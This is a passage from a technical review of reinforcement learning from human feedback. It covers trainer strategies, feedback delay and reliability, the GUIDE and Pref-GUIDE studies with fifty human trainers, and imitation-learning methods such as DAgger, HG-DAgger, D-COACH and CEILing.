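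Loftin's group based the algorithm SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) on this model and introduced it in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*. SABL starts with a set of possible target behaviours and, after each signal or silence from the trainer, gives more weight to the behaviours that make that response likely. A second version, I-SABL, also infers which strategy the trainer is using. In user studies, both versions learned faster than algorithms that treat feedback as a number, and tests with simulated trainers gave similar results.

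To find out which strategies people use, Loftin and colleagues had them train a virtual dog to chase away rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of twelve points on the edge of the screen, and the dog had to run to the correct side. In the first two studies, the trainers gave frequent praise but little punishment in 125 sessions and used both freely in 93. They relied mainly on punishment in 6 sessions and gave little feedback of any kind in 3.

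The researchers had recruited some of these people from dog-training groups, which often teach people to train with rewards alone. In a third study, which recruited paid workers online, 86% of the analysed sessions had frequent praise and punishment, and only 11% had mostly praise. A designer therefore has to know who the trainers are to interpret their silence.

The meaning of silence can also change within a session. In the first study, trainers ended 22 of 144 sessions with a different strategy than they started with. In ten of these, they first ignored wrong actions and later punished them. After that change, an agent that had correctly learned to treat silence as "no" would be wrong to keep doing so.

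Real people gave the wrong signal an estimated 8.5% of the time in the first two of these studies and 3.4% in the main part of the third, counting only explicit feedback. These error rates are much lower than for most of the simulated trainers in this field, although choosing the side with the rat is easy to judge. One participant blamed mixed-up buttons and another blamed bad timing, which the model doesn't cover.

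### Random delay

*DQN-TAMER* (Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2018) focuses mainly on timing. Its simulated trainer gives only +1 or −1, responds a varying number of steps late, sometimes doesn't respond, and may leave before the agent has finished learning.

The agent learns two things separately. A deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, estimates the task's future reward, Q. A second network estimates the trainer's feedback, H, as in Deep TAMER. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

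α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a)

Both weights start at 1, and α_h, the weight on the trainer's feedback, shrinks by 0.01% at every step. It halves after about 7,000 steps and eventually falls close to zero, so the feedback gradually loses its effect on the agent. This suits a trainer who wants to help the agent with its task, but not one who wants something different from what the task rewards.

In one test the agent navigated an eight-by-eight maze, and in another it drove a taxi to collect and deliver a passenger. The trainer approved of any move that reduced the distance to the target, measured as if there were no walls, and disapproved of all other moves. In the tests with delayed feedback, 30% of the signals came immediately, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late.

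In the maze, adding the signals to the task's reward helped an ordinary DQN agent as long as they were prompt. With the delay, the agent did no better than one without feedback. Arakawa and colleagues say that feedback can have "totally 'negative' effects" if the learner ignores the delay, but the results they describe show only that the benefit disappears.

Arithmetic shows how either could happen. Suppose the learner credits every signal to the latest move. If good and bad moves are equally common and follow one another at random, the 30% of signals that are prompt have the right sign, and so do half of the late ones, by chance. In total, 65% of signals are right, so delay alone makes a perfect trainer rather unreliable. But if the agent alternates between good and bad moves, every signal that is one step late has the wrong sign. Only 40% of the signals are then right, and the agent would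 do better to ignore them. An agent that repeatedly veers off course and corrects itself roughly follows this alternating pattern.

DQN-TAMER did best in the reported comparisons, although it assumed the wrong delays. Like Deep TAMER's even window, it gave delays of zero, one and two steps equal probability. This is encouraging for designers, who never know a trainer's exact delays. But the test was easy, because the assumed average of 1 step was close to the true average of 0.8 and no signal fell outside the window. The experiment doesn't show what happens with a trainer who is usually five steps late. DQN-TAMER also differed from the ordinary DQN agent in keeping feedback separate from reward, so some of its advantage may have nothing to do with delay.

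Less frequent feedback slowed every method that used it, and Deep TAMER was affected most because it learned only from feedback. When the trainer left after 30 attempts, Deep TAMER stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the task's reward. The researchers also had a real person train a small robot car in a maze through facial expressions. They report that the car learned well even though the software misread about 15% of the expressions, but they give no performance figures.

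### Spreading a signal over later actions

An agent that makes dozens of decisions a second gets no feedback on most of them. Mathewson and Pilarski (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning based Embodied Agents Modelling Human Users Through Interaction*, dealt with this by applying each signal to later decisions as well, which they call smearing. With a smear of 0.5, a signal counts in full at first, then half as much at the next decision, then a quarter, and so on. Smearing spreads a signal forwards, whereas TAMER and COACH spread it backwards over what the agent has already done. Smearing can help only if the agent keeps doing roughly what the trainer was judging.

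One test used a simulated robot whose right arm had to copy the movements of its left. The agent made about 33 decisions a second, and the simulated trainer commented on between 3% and 9% of them, or about one to three a second. Without feedback, the average error in the elbow angle was 0.22 radians. The best settings, with a smear of 0.5, reduced this to 0.12. The worst, with a smear of 0.9 and the highest feedback rate, increased it to 0.38.

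The researchers conclude that a moderate amount of smearing helps and that less frequent feedback works better. The evidence for this is weak. The best combination had only seven runs and the worst only four, with a standard error of 0.18, so the worst may not differ from no feedback. The feedback was right 60% of the time in the best combination and 90% of the time in the worst, which is hard to explain except by chance or the other settings. The paper also reports a feedback rate of 6% for the best combination, which is not among the rates listed as tested.

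### When more advice lowers the reward

Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, varied how often a trainer gave advice and how often that advice was correct. Their agent was a simulated robot that had to wipe both halves of a table and move a cup out of the way. The trainer was another agent that had already learned the task. It advised the robot on what to do next, so the results may not apply to training by approval and disapproval.

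Advice that was always right helped a great deal, even when the robot followed only a quarter of it. With advice that was right 75% of the time, the robot did little better than it would have done alone, and its reward fell slightly as the trainer went from advising on half of the steps to advising on all of them. At that accuracy, a robot that obeys follows a wrong instruction on about 6% of steps if it gets advice on a quarter of them, and on 25% if it gets advice on every step. In this task a single wrong action, such as trying to pick up the cup while holding the sponge, can end the attempt.

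With advice on a quarter of the steps, a trainer who was right 80% of the time was about as useful as no trainer, while one who was right 95% of the time was nearly as good as a perfect one. When the advice was poor, robots that ignored most of it did better than those that always obeyed. The exact figures depend on how easily the task goes wrong. Griffith's Pac-Man agent benefited from feedback that was right 80% of the time, but it could weigh the labels against one another and against its own experience, whereas a robot that always obeys acts on each piece of advice separately.

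*Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) examines how far an agent should trust advice. The agent crosses a frozen lake of 144 tiles, a fifth of which are holes. Before it starts, an adviser rates some of the tiles from −2 to +2. Dagenais and David also set an uncertainty between 0 and 0.8, and the higher it is, the less the ratings change the agent's initial policy.

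Over 10,000 attempts, an agent without advice reached the goal about 700 times on average. An agent advised by a program that rated all 144 tiles with no uncertainty averaged 9,900. When one of the researchers, who knew the whole map, rated roughly seven tiles (about 5%), the agent reached the goal 8,051 times, about as often as with the program's full ratings at an uncertainty of 0.4. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, advised agents did not do significantly better than unadvised ones.

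The uncertainty in this experiment reduced the weight the agent gave to the advice, not the quality of the advice, so the scores fell for the same reason as in Griffith's test with C set too low. The experiment also used only one map and one human adviser, who gave all the advice in advance. But it shows how much a few well-chosen pieces of advice can achieve if the agent gives them enough weight.

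### Mistakes that don't average out

Nearly all of these simulated trainers make independent mistakes, so one wrong signal doesn't make the next any more or less likely to be wrong. This is the easiest kind of mistake for an algorithm to handle. A careless trainer who presses the wrong button at random one time in five is right 80% of the time. So is a mistaken trainer who has misunderstood the task in one situation out of five and always presses the wrong button there, but is right everywhere else. After eleven signals about the same action, the majority of the careless trainer's signals are wrong only about 1% of the time, while the majority of the mistaken trainer's are still wrong in a fifth of situations. If the mistaken trainer disapproves of a good action eleven times, Policy Shaping with C = 0.8 puts the odds that the action is bad at about four million to one.

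Cederborg and colleagues concede in a footnote that a person who misjudges a move once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Cruz and colleagues saw something similar in their artificial trainers. The agent that had earned the most reward in its own training made a poor trainer. It had usually taken the short route through the task and had never visited some of the other states, so its advice in those states was worthless. An agent that had earned much less reward but had explored both routes taught better.

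Real delays aren't random either. The people who trained Deep TAMER on Bowling waited to see the pins fall, so their delays depended on what they were judging. The simulated trainers also behave the same way throughout training, except for the one that leaves in the DQN-TAMER tests. None of them becomes stricter as the agent improves. Policy Shaping would be slow to adapt to such a change because it pools old labels with new ones.

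A simulated test is therefore most informative when an algorithm fails it. An algorithm that can't handle random mistakes is unlikely to work with human trainers, but handling them well doesn't mean it can handle mistakes that follow a pattern.

One way to reduce the problem is to measure the trainer's reliability during training. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, extended Policy Shaping to do this for several trainers at once. The agent compares each trainer's signals with its own best guess about which actions are right. Suppose it is 90% sure that an action is right, and a trainer has approved of it eight times and disapproved twice. The new estimate of that trainer's consistency for this action is

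(0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 10 = 0.74

The agent repeats the calculation with the updated estimate, then averages the results over the states it visits.

In a test on Pac-Man, eight simulated trainers had true consistencies from 0.2 to 0.9, and the estimates of their consistency all approached the correct values. The agent learned faster than it did without feedback or when it assumed that every trainer had a consistency of 0.8. A trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to interpret the first trainer's signals as meaning the opposite.

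The estimate gives more weight to recent evidence, so it could in principle follow a trainer who becomes tired or careless. However, the researchers tested only trainers whose reliability stayed the same. They also point out that a single average for each trainer can't show that someone is unreliable only in certain situations, as the mistaken trainer is.

The method also scores trainers partly by the task's reward. Yamagata and colleagues note that a low score may mean the fault lies in the reward rather than the trainer, and they suggest that a supervisor check both. If the ball robot is rewarded for touching the ball but its trainer now wants it to stop half a metre short, the trainer will disapprove of the steps that earn the reward. Without a supervisor's check, the robot could rate this trainer as usually wrong and treat each "bad" as encouragement.

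## GUIDE: fifty trainers giving continuous feedback

Researchers need many real people to test how an algorithm copes with trainers whose standards may rise as the agent improves. For *GUIDE*, a team from Duke University and the Army Research Laboratory recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the tasks or the algorithms, and paid each $20. This is a large sample for agents that learn from images, but the team is wrong to call it the largest among related studies, since 79 people trained agents in one of Knox and colleagues' Tetris experiments.

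### Three games

In Bowling, a version of the Atari game, the agent chooses where to release the ball, how far it rolls before swerving, and which way it swerves. In Find Treasure, the agent has 15 seconds to find a treasure in a maze. It sees from above only the parts of the maze it has uncovered. It picks a point to head for, and a simple planning program takes it there. The agent loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for finding the treasure. Hide-and-Seek has the same rewards, but the target is a hider that a fixed program moves away whenever the agent comes near.

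TAMER compares its predictions for every available action, but an agent that can head for any point on a map has too many actions to compare. GUIDE therefore uses Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method in which one network estimates Q(s, a) and another learns to pick the action with the highest estimate.

### A score at every step

The trainer hovers a mouse, and the program reads its position at every time step as a score from −1 (bad) to +1 (good). According to *Pref-GUIDE*, ten scores cover five seconds, so the program records one every half second, or about 1,200 in ten minutes. Deep TAMER's bowling trainers gave a signal about every 1.25 seconds. But not every GUIDE score is a separate judgement, because the program keeps recording the same score while the mouse is still.

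Hovering also means that trainers can't withhold feedback by doing nothing. If a GUIDE trainer leaves the mouse at +0.6 and looks away, the agent keeps receiving positive feedback whatever it does, whereas a TAMER agent learns nothing while its trainer is distracted.

To allow for reaction time, the program applies each score to what the agent was doing two seconds earlier in Bowling and one second earlier in the two maze games. The researchers chose these values after trying the games themselves. If a trainer in a maze game takes 1.5 seconds to react, the program credits each score to the decision after the one the trainer meant. This does little harm while the agent keeps doing the same thing. If the agent alternates between three seconds in the right direction and three in the wrong one, one score in six goes to the wrong kind of decision. If it changes direction every second, half the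 scores do.

The program then adds the score f to the game's own reward:

r = r_game + f

DDPG maximises the discounted total of r, with γ = 0.99, so it uses approval as reward, as in Cobot. The rewards in the maze games keep the agent from prolonging the game to collect approval. Each step carries a penalty of 1 and the trainer can give at most +1, so the agent never gains by staying in the maze, and it gets the 10 points only by reaching the target. In a game without a time penalty, an agent that gives this much weight to future rewards might walk in circles to collect approval.

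While the trainer gives feedback, another network learns to predict the trainer's score from what the agent sees and does. The program holds back one run in five to check these predictions. When the trainer leaves, the network supplies f instead. In Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* (2024), Duke's own account of the project, Boyuan Chen, who runs the lab, defends using a coach who is worse at the game than the pupil by pointing out that many sports coaches have never been champions. The comparison fits the human trainers better than the network, which is trained only on a few minutes of one person's feedback.

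### Results for the top scorers and for everyone

Before training, all 50 trainers took six short cognitive tests. The researchers report results for the 15 highest scorers and for the whole group. This split is fairer than Knox and Stone's comparison of their best and worst mountain-car trainers, because it doesn't depend on how well anyone's agent did.

The trainers gave feedback for ten minutes, and the agents then trained for ten more minutes with the stand-in. (*Pref-GUIDE* lists the Bowling recordings as five minutes long.) At regular intervals, the researchers tested a saved copy of each agent in conditions it hadn't encountered. Each test was one game of Bowling or 100 attempts at a maze game.

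The researchers compared GUIDE with a version of Deep TAMER for continuous actions and with two standard algorithms, DDPG and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). DDPG and SAC used only the game's reward, except that in the maze games the researchers also gave DDPG a hand-designed reward for exploring and for getting close to the target once it was in view.

All the methods did about equally well in Bowling. In the maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than DDPG's and up to 50% higher than Deep TAMER's. GUIDE also reached the level of the ordinary reinforcement learners in half the training time. These figures seem to describe the agents of the 15 top-scoring trainers, because the paper reports a separate result for all 50. The agents of all 50 trainers beat DDPG "by a large margin", for which the paper gives no number, and beat Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points.

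In the paper, the 30% is the improvement over DDPG, which had no human trainer, but Pratt School of Engineering presents it as an improvement over other human-guided methods.

The top scorers' agents also came closer to matching the agents trained with the hand-designed reward. Since the average for all 50 trainers includes the top 15, the top scorers differ more from the other 35 than from that average. For example, if the top 15 had a success rate of 70% and the whole group 60%, the other 35 would average about 56%.

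The average score can be high even when many trainers fail, so the researchers counted how many trainers got their agent to each of a series of scores. In the maze games, more trainers reached a given score with GUIDE than with Deep TAMER. In Bowling, the two methods were close.

Part of the benefit came from better searching. In Find Treasure, after only two minutes of feedback, the top scorers' agents were uncovering the maze faster than DDPG's. Later in training, DDPG learned to explore at a similar rate without human feedback.

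### What the comparisons leave open

GUIDE and DDPG use the same learner and differ mainly in the added score, so the comparison is good evidence that the feedback helped. It doesn't show that the feedback had to be continuous or fast.

The lead over Deep TAMER is much harder to interpret. GUIDE's trainers gave graded scores at every step instead of occasional signals of "good" or "bad". GUIDE also handles delay differently and looks further ahead than the next signal. Perhaps most importantly, it receives the game's own reward, including the 10 points for the treasure, which Deep TAMER does not use. Any of these differences could explain the lead. The study did not round GUIDE's scores to −1, 0 or +1, which would have tested the value of graded feedback, or discard three scores out of four, which would have tested the feedback rate.

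The researchers also didn't vary the delay, so the study can't show whether quicker feedback works better. The delay settings may also have put Deep TAMER at a disadvantage. In the maze games, it applied each signal to behaviour between 0.2 and 1 second earlier. The researchers' own trials had suggested a delay of one second for these games, which is the upper limit of that window. If people pressed "good" or "bad" as late as they moved the mouse, many signals would have missed the behaviour they referred to.

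The Deep TAMER baseline may be able to do better than it did in the GUIDE paper. Zhang, Ji and Chen (2024) tested the same version on the same games with 50 trainers in *CREW*, which describes the software platform GUIDE ran on. With the 15 top scorers, Deep TAMER beat DDPG and SAC by an average of 10 points in Bowling, learned faster in Find Treasure, and did about as well in Hide-and-Seek. The Bowling result doesn't match the GUIDE paper, where all the methods were about equal, although the two studies may have stopped Bowling at different times. The GUIDE paper also doesn't make clear whether the same people used both kinds of feedback. If they did, practice could have favoured the kind they used second, or tiredness the kind they used first.

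The study also can't show how easily a trainer can redirect an agent, because every trainer was teaching the agent to do what the game already rewarded.

### Quick reactions or good spatial judgement

The cognitive tests relate more directly to speed, because one of them measured reaction time. Each test had six trials. The table shows which results correlated with better-trained agents in each study, and all the correlations listed are positive.

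| Test | What the person does | *GUIDE*, continuous feedback | Zhang and colleagues, discrete feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation | Finds the one piece of three that can't be rotated to match a target | One of the two best predictors of overall success | Significant for Find Treasure and the total score |
| Mental fitting | Finds the one piece of three that fits a target | One of the two best predictors of overall success | Significant for Find Treasure and the total score |
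| Theory of behaviour | Predicts where a moving ball will be a second later | None singled out | Significant for Find Treasure |
| Reflex | Clicks when the screen turns green | Linked to Hide-and-Seek | Significant for Hide-and-Seek |
| Eye alignment | Lines up a ball with a distant target by eye | None singled out | None singled out |
| Spatial mapping | Recognises a maze from a video of an agent moving through it | None singled out | Not analysed, because scores hardly differed once outliers were out |

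Reaction speed mattered in one game, and spatial reasoning predicted success overall. But Zhang and colleagues think one game, Find Treasure, accounts for most of the correlation between the tests and the total score.

The strength of these relationships is unclear. *GUIDE* gives the correlation between people's test ranking and their agents' performance as 7.522, which must be a misprint, since a correlation can't be greater than 1. If the reported p-value of 0.001 is right and covers all 50 people, the correlation is about 0.45, and the tests account for roughly a fifth of the variation between agents. The abilities themselves may matter more than this, because the tests are crude. The mental rotation test, for example, has six questions with three options each, so someone who guesses will get two right on average.

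The result for reflexes is less certain than the one for spatial reasoning. Five usable tests and three games make fifteen pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold, an average of 0.75 would be "significant" by chance alone. A figure caption in *CREW* also implies that only the correlations for Find Treasure were significant, which contradicts the main text. The link appeared in both studies, but that is weaker support if the same people took part in both.

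Both papers suggest that trainers with faster reactions matched their feedback more closely to the right decisions. This may be part of the explanation, but it is doubtful because the agent makes a decision every half second, so reacting a tenth of a second sooner moves each signal by only a fifth of a decision. The reflex test may instead reflect attentiveness or experience with video games. Pratt School of Engineering suggests that training might improve these abilities, but these correlations can't show that improving them would make anyone a better trainer.

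### From scores to comparisons

GUIDE's stand-in assumes that the trainer follows a fixed rule, so the same behaviour always gets about the same score. *Pref-GUIDE*, from the same lab, drops this assumption. It uses the recordings of GUIDE's 50 trainers and starts each agent from its saved state when the trainer left. Only the stand-in changes, so comparing Pref-GUIDE with GUIDE is much cleaner than comparing GUIDE with Deep TAMER.

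Each recording is made up of short clips containing three consecutive images, the agent's actions and the trainer's score. The program takes ten clips in a row, about five seconds of play, and compares every clip with every other, which gives 45 pairs. In each pair, it ranks the clip with the higher score above the other, or records a tie if the scores differ by less than 5% of the full range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1). It then moves the ten-clip window forward by one clip and repeats the comparisons.

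A network learns to give each clip a reward r that fits these results. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that the trainer prefers clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If A's reward is higher by 1, the model expects the trainer to prefer A 73% of the time.

This can help when a trainer's standards change. Suppose a trainer always scores exploring 0.4 higher than dithering but becomes stricter halfway through, so that exploring drops from +0.6 to −0.1 and dithering from +0.2 to −0.5. Meanwhile, the agent improves, dithering 80% of the time in the first half and exploring 80% of the time in the second. Over the whole session, exploring averages 0.04 and dithering 0.06. A model fitted to the raw scores would therefore rate dithering slightly higher, even though the trainer always preferred exploring. Comparisons within five seconds hardly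 ever mix the two halves, so they almost always rank exploring higher.

Comparisons discard the size of a difference. A trainer whose mouse slips from 0.50 to 0.61 produces the same label as one who moves it from −0.9 to +0.9. Comparisons also don't determine the zero point. Adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the comparisons, but in a maze game it could offset the penalty for each step and make it worthwhile for the agent to stay in the maze. The designer therefore has to control the scale of the rewards separately.

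When trained on the recordings of the 15 top scorers, the new stand-in significantly outperformed GUIDE's in all three games. With the recordings of all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE's in Find Treasure. The researchers blame noisy and biased feedback from some of the trainers. That seems plausible, since fitting raw scores averages out small mouse wobbles, while a comparison turns any wobble larger than 0.1 into a definite preference.

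### Fifty models vote

The researchers address this by combining the trainers' preferences in a vote. Each of the 50 people already has a model trained on their own comparisons. For every pair of clips, each model votes for the one it gives the higher reward, or splits its vote if the two rewards are nearly equal. If 30 models vote for A, 10 vote for B and 10 split their votes, the label for the pair is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7. A final model learns from these labels and replaces the trainer.

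Voting gave the best results in every game, and did about as well with all 50 trainers as with the top 15. In Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek, it beat DDPG with the hand-designed reward, which *GUIDE* had treated as an upper bound. But that reward was only an expert's guess at what would help. For example, moving closer to a target isn't always the quickest way through a maze.

Recording how strongly the voters agreed (0.7 instead of "A") worked better than recording only the majority's choice. In the two maze games, voting also beat a single model trained on everyone's data. For Bowling, *Pref-GUIDE* contradicts itself about whether voting or the single model did better.

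The researchers then checked who had cast the winning votes. The 15 people with the lowest test scores, 30% of the group, cast 29% to 30% of them, depending on the game, and the top 15 cast 30% to 31%. The researchers see this as a sign of balance between the groups. These shares also mean that the low scorers' models agreed with the consensus nearly as often as the top scorers' models did, even in Find Treasure, where the individual stand-ins had done worse than GUIDE's. Perhaps most pairs were easy to judge, and the low scorers' models went wrong on a few that mattered.

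Voting limits the influence of a poor trainer, but also that of a good one. All 50 people were teaching the same task. If one of them had wanted the agent to search the edges of the maze first, the other 49 would have outvoted them. Cobot, which kept a separate policy for each user, would have allowed for that preference. Voting also needs far more human effort than the individual method. For each maze game, the 50 trainers gave a total of 500 minutes of feedback, and the vote could happen only after they had all finished.

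### Did the trainers' standards drift?

*Pref-GUIDE* rests on the claim that people change their standards during training, for example by first rewarding an agent for exploring and later expecting it to go straight for the target. To support this, the researchers ran the clips through DINO, a network that turns images into lists of numbers. They used t-SNE to place the clips on a flat map, with similar clips close together, and coloured each clip by its score. If similar behaviour always received similar scores, the map would show patches of a single colour. The colours were mixed for most trainers, although less clearly in Bowling.

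For one trainer, the researchers also picked eight clips from each game and paired each with its nearest neighbour on the map among clips at least 100 time steps away. The clips in each pair looked nearly identical but had very different scores.

This is good evidence that a short clip doesn't determine the score, but much weaker evidence of drift. If the trainer had become stricter, the later clip in each pair should usually have the lower score, and the gap should grow with the time between them. The researchers report neither pattern. Random inconsistency would produce the same mixture of colours, as would a distracted trainer who left the mouse where it was.

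The clips also leave out some of what the trainer saw, because three images cover only about a second and a half. In the maze games, they show which areas the agent has uncovered but not the route it took. An agent walking back along a corridor may be leaving a dead end for the first time or pacing the corridor for the third. A trainer with consistent standards could approve of leaving the dead end and disapprove of the pacing.

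The improvement from short windows is indirect evidence for drift. Agents did worse when the researchers instead compared clips from the whole session, using the top 15 trainers. But an attempt at a maze lasts up to 15 seconds, so two clips within five seconds of each other usually come from the same attempt and share a maze and recent history as well as the trainer's standard. Short windows would therefore help even if context, rather than drift, caused the scores to differ.

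Policy-dependent feedback, as in the virtual-dog experiment, is harder to rule out because it can produce the same downward trend as drift. To tell the two apart, researchers could bring back an early, clumsy version of the agent near the end of a session and let it play for a while. If the trainer's scores for the same behaviour went back up, the trainer would have been judging it against the agent's usual level. If the scores stayed low, the trainer's standards would have risen.

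## Robots that imitate human corrections and takeovers

GUIDE's trainers could rate an agent's actions but couldn't show it what to do instead. A person who can operate a robot can demonstrate what to do, and the robot can copy them. In the simplest kind of copying, *behavioural cloning*, a program records the states a skilled person encounters and the action they take in each, then fits a policy that predicts the action from the state. This needs no reward rule and no trial and error. But the robot learns only about situations the skilled person encountered, and its own mistakes soon lead it into unfamiliar ones.

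### How copying errors compound

Suppose a car has learned to stay in its lane from recordings of a careful driver. If it steers a little too far right, it reaches a position the driver was never in. It has no example to follow there, so it will probably steer wrongly again. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy with error probability ε in the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average in a run of T steps, compared with Tε if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

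They cite the case of a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the item before. During training the previous item is always correct, and the program gets the next one wrong with probability ε. When it runs by itself, it works from its own last answer, so a mistake spoils every later answer until another mistake happens to cancel it. The expected number of wrong answers is

T/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹) / 4ε

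With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this is about 29 instead of 1.

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The program first trains a policy to imitate the expert's demonstrations. The policy then acts, and the expert gives the right action for each state it reaches. The program adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy and repeats. After a few rounds, the data include the positions that the car's mistakes lead to, along with what a good driver would do there.

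If the new policy errs with probability ε in the states it reaches by itself, its total cost over T steps exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. When an expert could recover within a few steps, u is small, and the extra cost grows at most in proportion to T. If the mistake puts the car in a ditch, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than for behavioural cloning.

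DAgger also trains on all the answers the expert has given. This suits an expert whose judgement never changes, but if a person changes their mind in the fifth round, their new answers have to outweigh those from the first four.

### Letting the driver decide when to take over

In the simplest version of DAgger, a human driver steers while the car ignores the wheel and only records what they did. In another version, a weighted random choice at each step determines whether the car follows the person or the policy. Both make it hard to drive normally, because people steer by watching how the car responds. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, argue that random switching feels like a delay in the controls. People may overcorrect in response, as pilots do when their corrections set an aircraft oscillating, and the robot then learns the overcorrections.

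In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the policy drives a car until the person judges that the car is in an unsafe position. The person then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The program records the person's actions only during takeovers and retrains the policy after each round. Unlike the systems that combine takeovers with reinforcement learning, HG-DAgger doesn't use a reward.

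Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with behavioural cloning and DAgger on a two-lane road, where the learner's car had to weave between stationary cars about 30 metres apart. All three methods started with the same 10,000 recorded human actions, then received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. HG-DAgger used fewer in its last round because the policy rarely needed help by then.

In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two methods, judged by how often the car crashed or left the road. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds. Under DAgger, the person controlled 85% of steps in the first round but only 44% in the fifth, and Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay in the controls spoiled the later data. This is plausible, but DAgger and HG-DAgger also collect data from different situations, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of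 the delay.

The researchers then trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board. In the test drives, the cloned policy had 1 collision and left the road 6 times. DAgger had 1 collision and left the road once, while HG-DAgger did neither. HG-DAgger's steering was also 21% closer to a human driver's than DAgger's was, based on how often each steering angle occurred. However, judging by the reported rates, the cloned policy and DAgger drove only about a kilometre each. If HG-DAgger drove about as far, its true collision rate could still be as high as three per kilometre. Kelly and colleagues warn that the test was too short to prove much.

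Takeovers also showed where the policy was likely to fail. HG-DAgger trains several networks and measures how much they disagree about what to do, which Kelly and colleagues call doubt. It records the doubt each time a person takes over and sets a threshold by averaging the last quarter of these values. In simulation, when the finished policy started from positions with doubt below the threshold, it had one-twelfth as many collisions per metre as from similar positions above it, and left the road one-twentieth as often.

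### "More to the left"

HG-DAgger needs a trainer who can drive, whereas a trainer using Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's COACH only has to indicate the direction in which an action should change. This corrective method is different from MacGlashan's algorithm, which has the same acronym. According to *CueLearner*, the original version estimates the size of each error from earlier feedback in that state. In 2018, Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues presented a version for policies that work from camera images in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*. They called it D-COACH, for Deep COACH, but it is unrelated to the Deep COACH that learned to find gold in Minecraft.

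If the agent takes action a, the trainer's signal h is +1 for "more", −1 for "less", or 0 for no correction. The program calculates a target,

y = a + h × e

where e is a preset error size, and adjusts the network so that its action in that state moves towards y. Suppose the steering value is 0.2, with positive values to the right, and e is 1. A press of "left" sets the target at −0.8, but a single update moves the network only a small part of the way there.

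The program also stores each state with its target and regularly retrains on a random sample of these pairs. *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces* (2019), a later paper on D-COACH, explains that the network learns from a new correction before it replays old ones, so that the latest advice takes effect at once. A stored target can be well past the correct action, because the trainer never said how far left to go. The trainer's later corrections to the right can offset the error, and the program discards the oldest corrections when the store is full.

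Ten people, each with about five minutes' practice, trained agents to balance a pole on a cart and to drive a simulated racing car. In both tasks, the agents learned faster than agents trained on the task's reward alone with DDPG, the algorithm GUIDE uses, but did worse than agents trained by a simulated trainer that made no mistakes. One experienced trainer spent about 75 minutes training a driving agent, which then averaged 903 on random tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game. Of the deep reinforcement learning programs compared, the best scored 906 and the others between 343 and 838.

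In further tests, simulated trainers gave corrections less often over time, as people tend to do. Agents that stored and replayed corrections learned more from a trainer who was wrong 20% of the time than agents without stored corrections learned from a perfect trainer. The mistakes were random, as in the other simulations, which makes them easier to average out.

D-COACH has no special mechanism for feedback delay. It applies each correction to the state when the signal arrives. The racing game ran at about 20 decisions a second, so even a trainer who reacts in 0.2 seconds is about four decisions late. This often does little harm, because a car that was too far right four decisions ago is usually still too far right, so "left" is still good advice. A late "bad" is riskier, because it can penalise a correction that the car has already begun.

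*CueLearner* tests whether a trainer can change a finished policy, which most of these studies leave out. The program learns to predict directional corrections and then applies them to the existing policy's actions. In one simulation, a four-legged robot had passed obstacles on the left and right equally often. After learning from about 500 corrections to prefer one side, it chose that side 96% of the time, and its success rate in reaching the goal didn't fall. This worked only for modest changes. In a building very different from the one it had trained in, the corrected robot did slightly worse than before.

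Programs gave the corrections in most of these tests, but the researchers themselves gave 500 corrections in under 40 minutes to train a policy for a real robot. Their rate of about 13 corrections a minute is about a ninth of the rate at which GUIDE records scores.

### Approving, correcting and taking over in one study

Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2022), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, compared several kinds of feedback in a study with 12 participants, who had five minutes to get used to the controls. They trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks, such as closing a microwave door and unplugging a charger. Every policy started with the same 10 demonstrations and then trained with a person for 100 attempts.

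The researchers' own method, CEILing, uses two kinds of feedback. The person can correct the arm's movement with a gamepad or, if the situation is beyond rescue, press a button to mark what follows as bad. The program treats everything else as good. In training, it minimises

−q log π(s, a)

for each recorded action, where π(s, a) is the probability of that action under the policy. The weight q is 1 for the robot's own acceptable actions and 0 for bad ones. Corrected actions get a larger weight because there are fewer of them. If people correct 15% of the recorded actions, each corrected action counts about 5.7 times as much as an uncorrected one.

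Each of the other methods uses only part of this information. With approval only, the program copies the robot's own good actions and discards the bad ones. HG-DAgger copies only the corrections. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR) copies the corrections and the robot actions the person left alone, but gives the person no way to mark an action as bad. The table shows the share of test attempts that succeeded.

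| Task | Approval only | HG-DAgger | IWR | CEILing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close microwave | 81% | 74% | 88% | 92% |
| Push button | 41% | 80% | 92% | 94% |
| Take lid off saucepan | 42% | 71% | 80% | 91% |
| Unplug charger | 32% | 66% | 81% | 90% |

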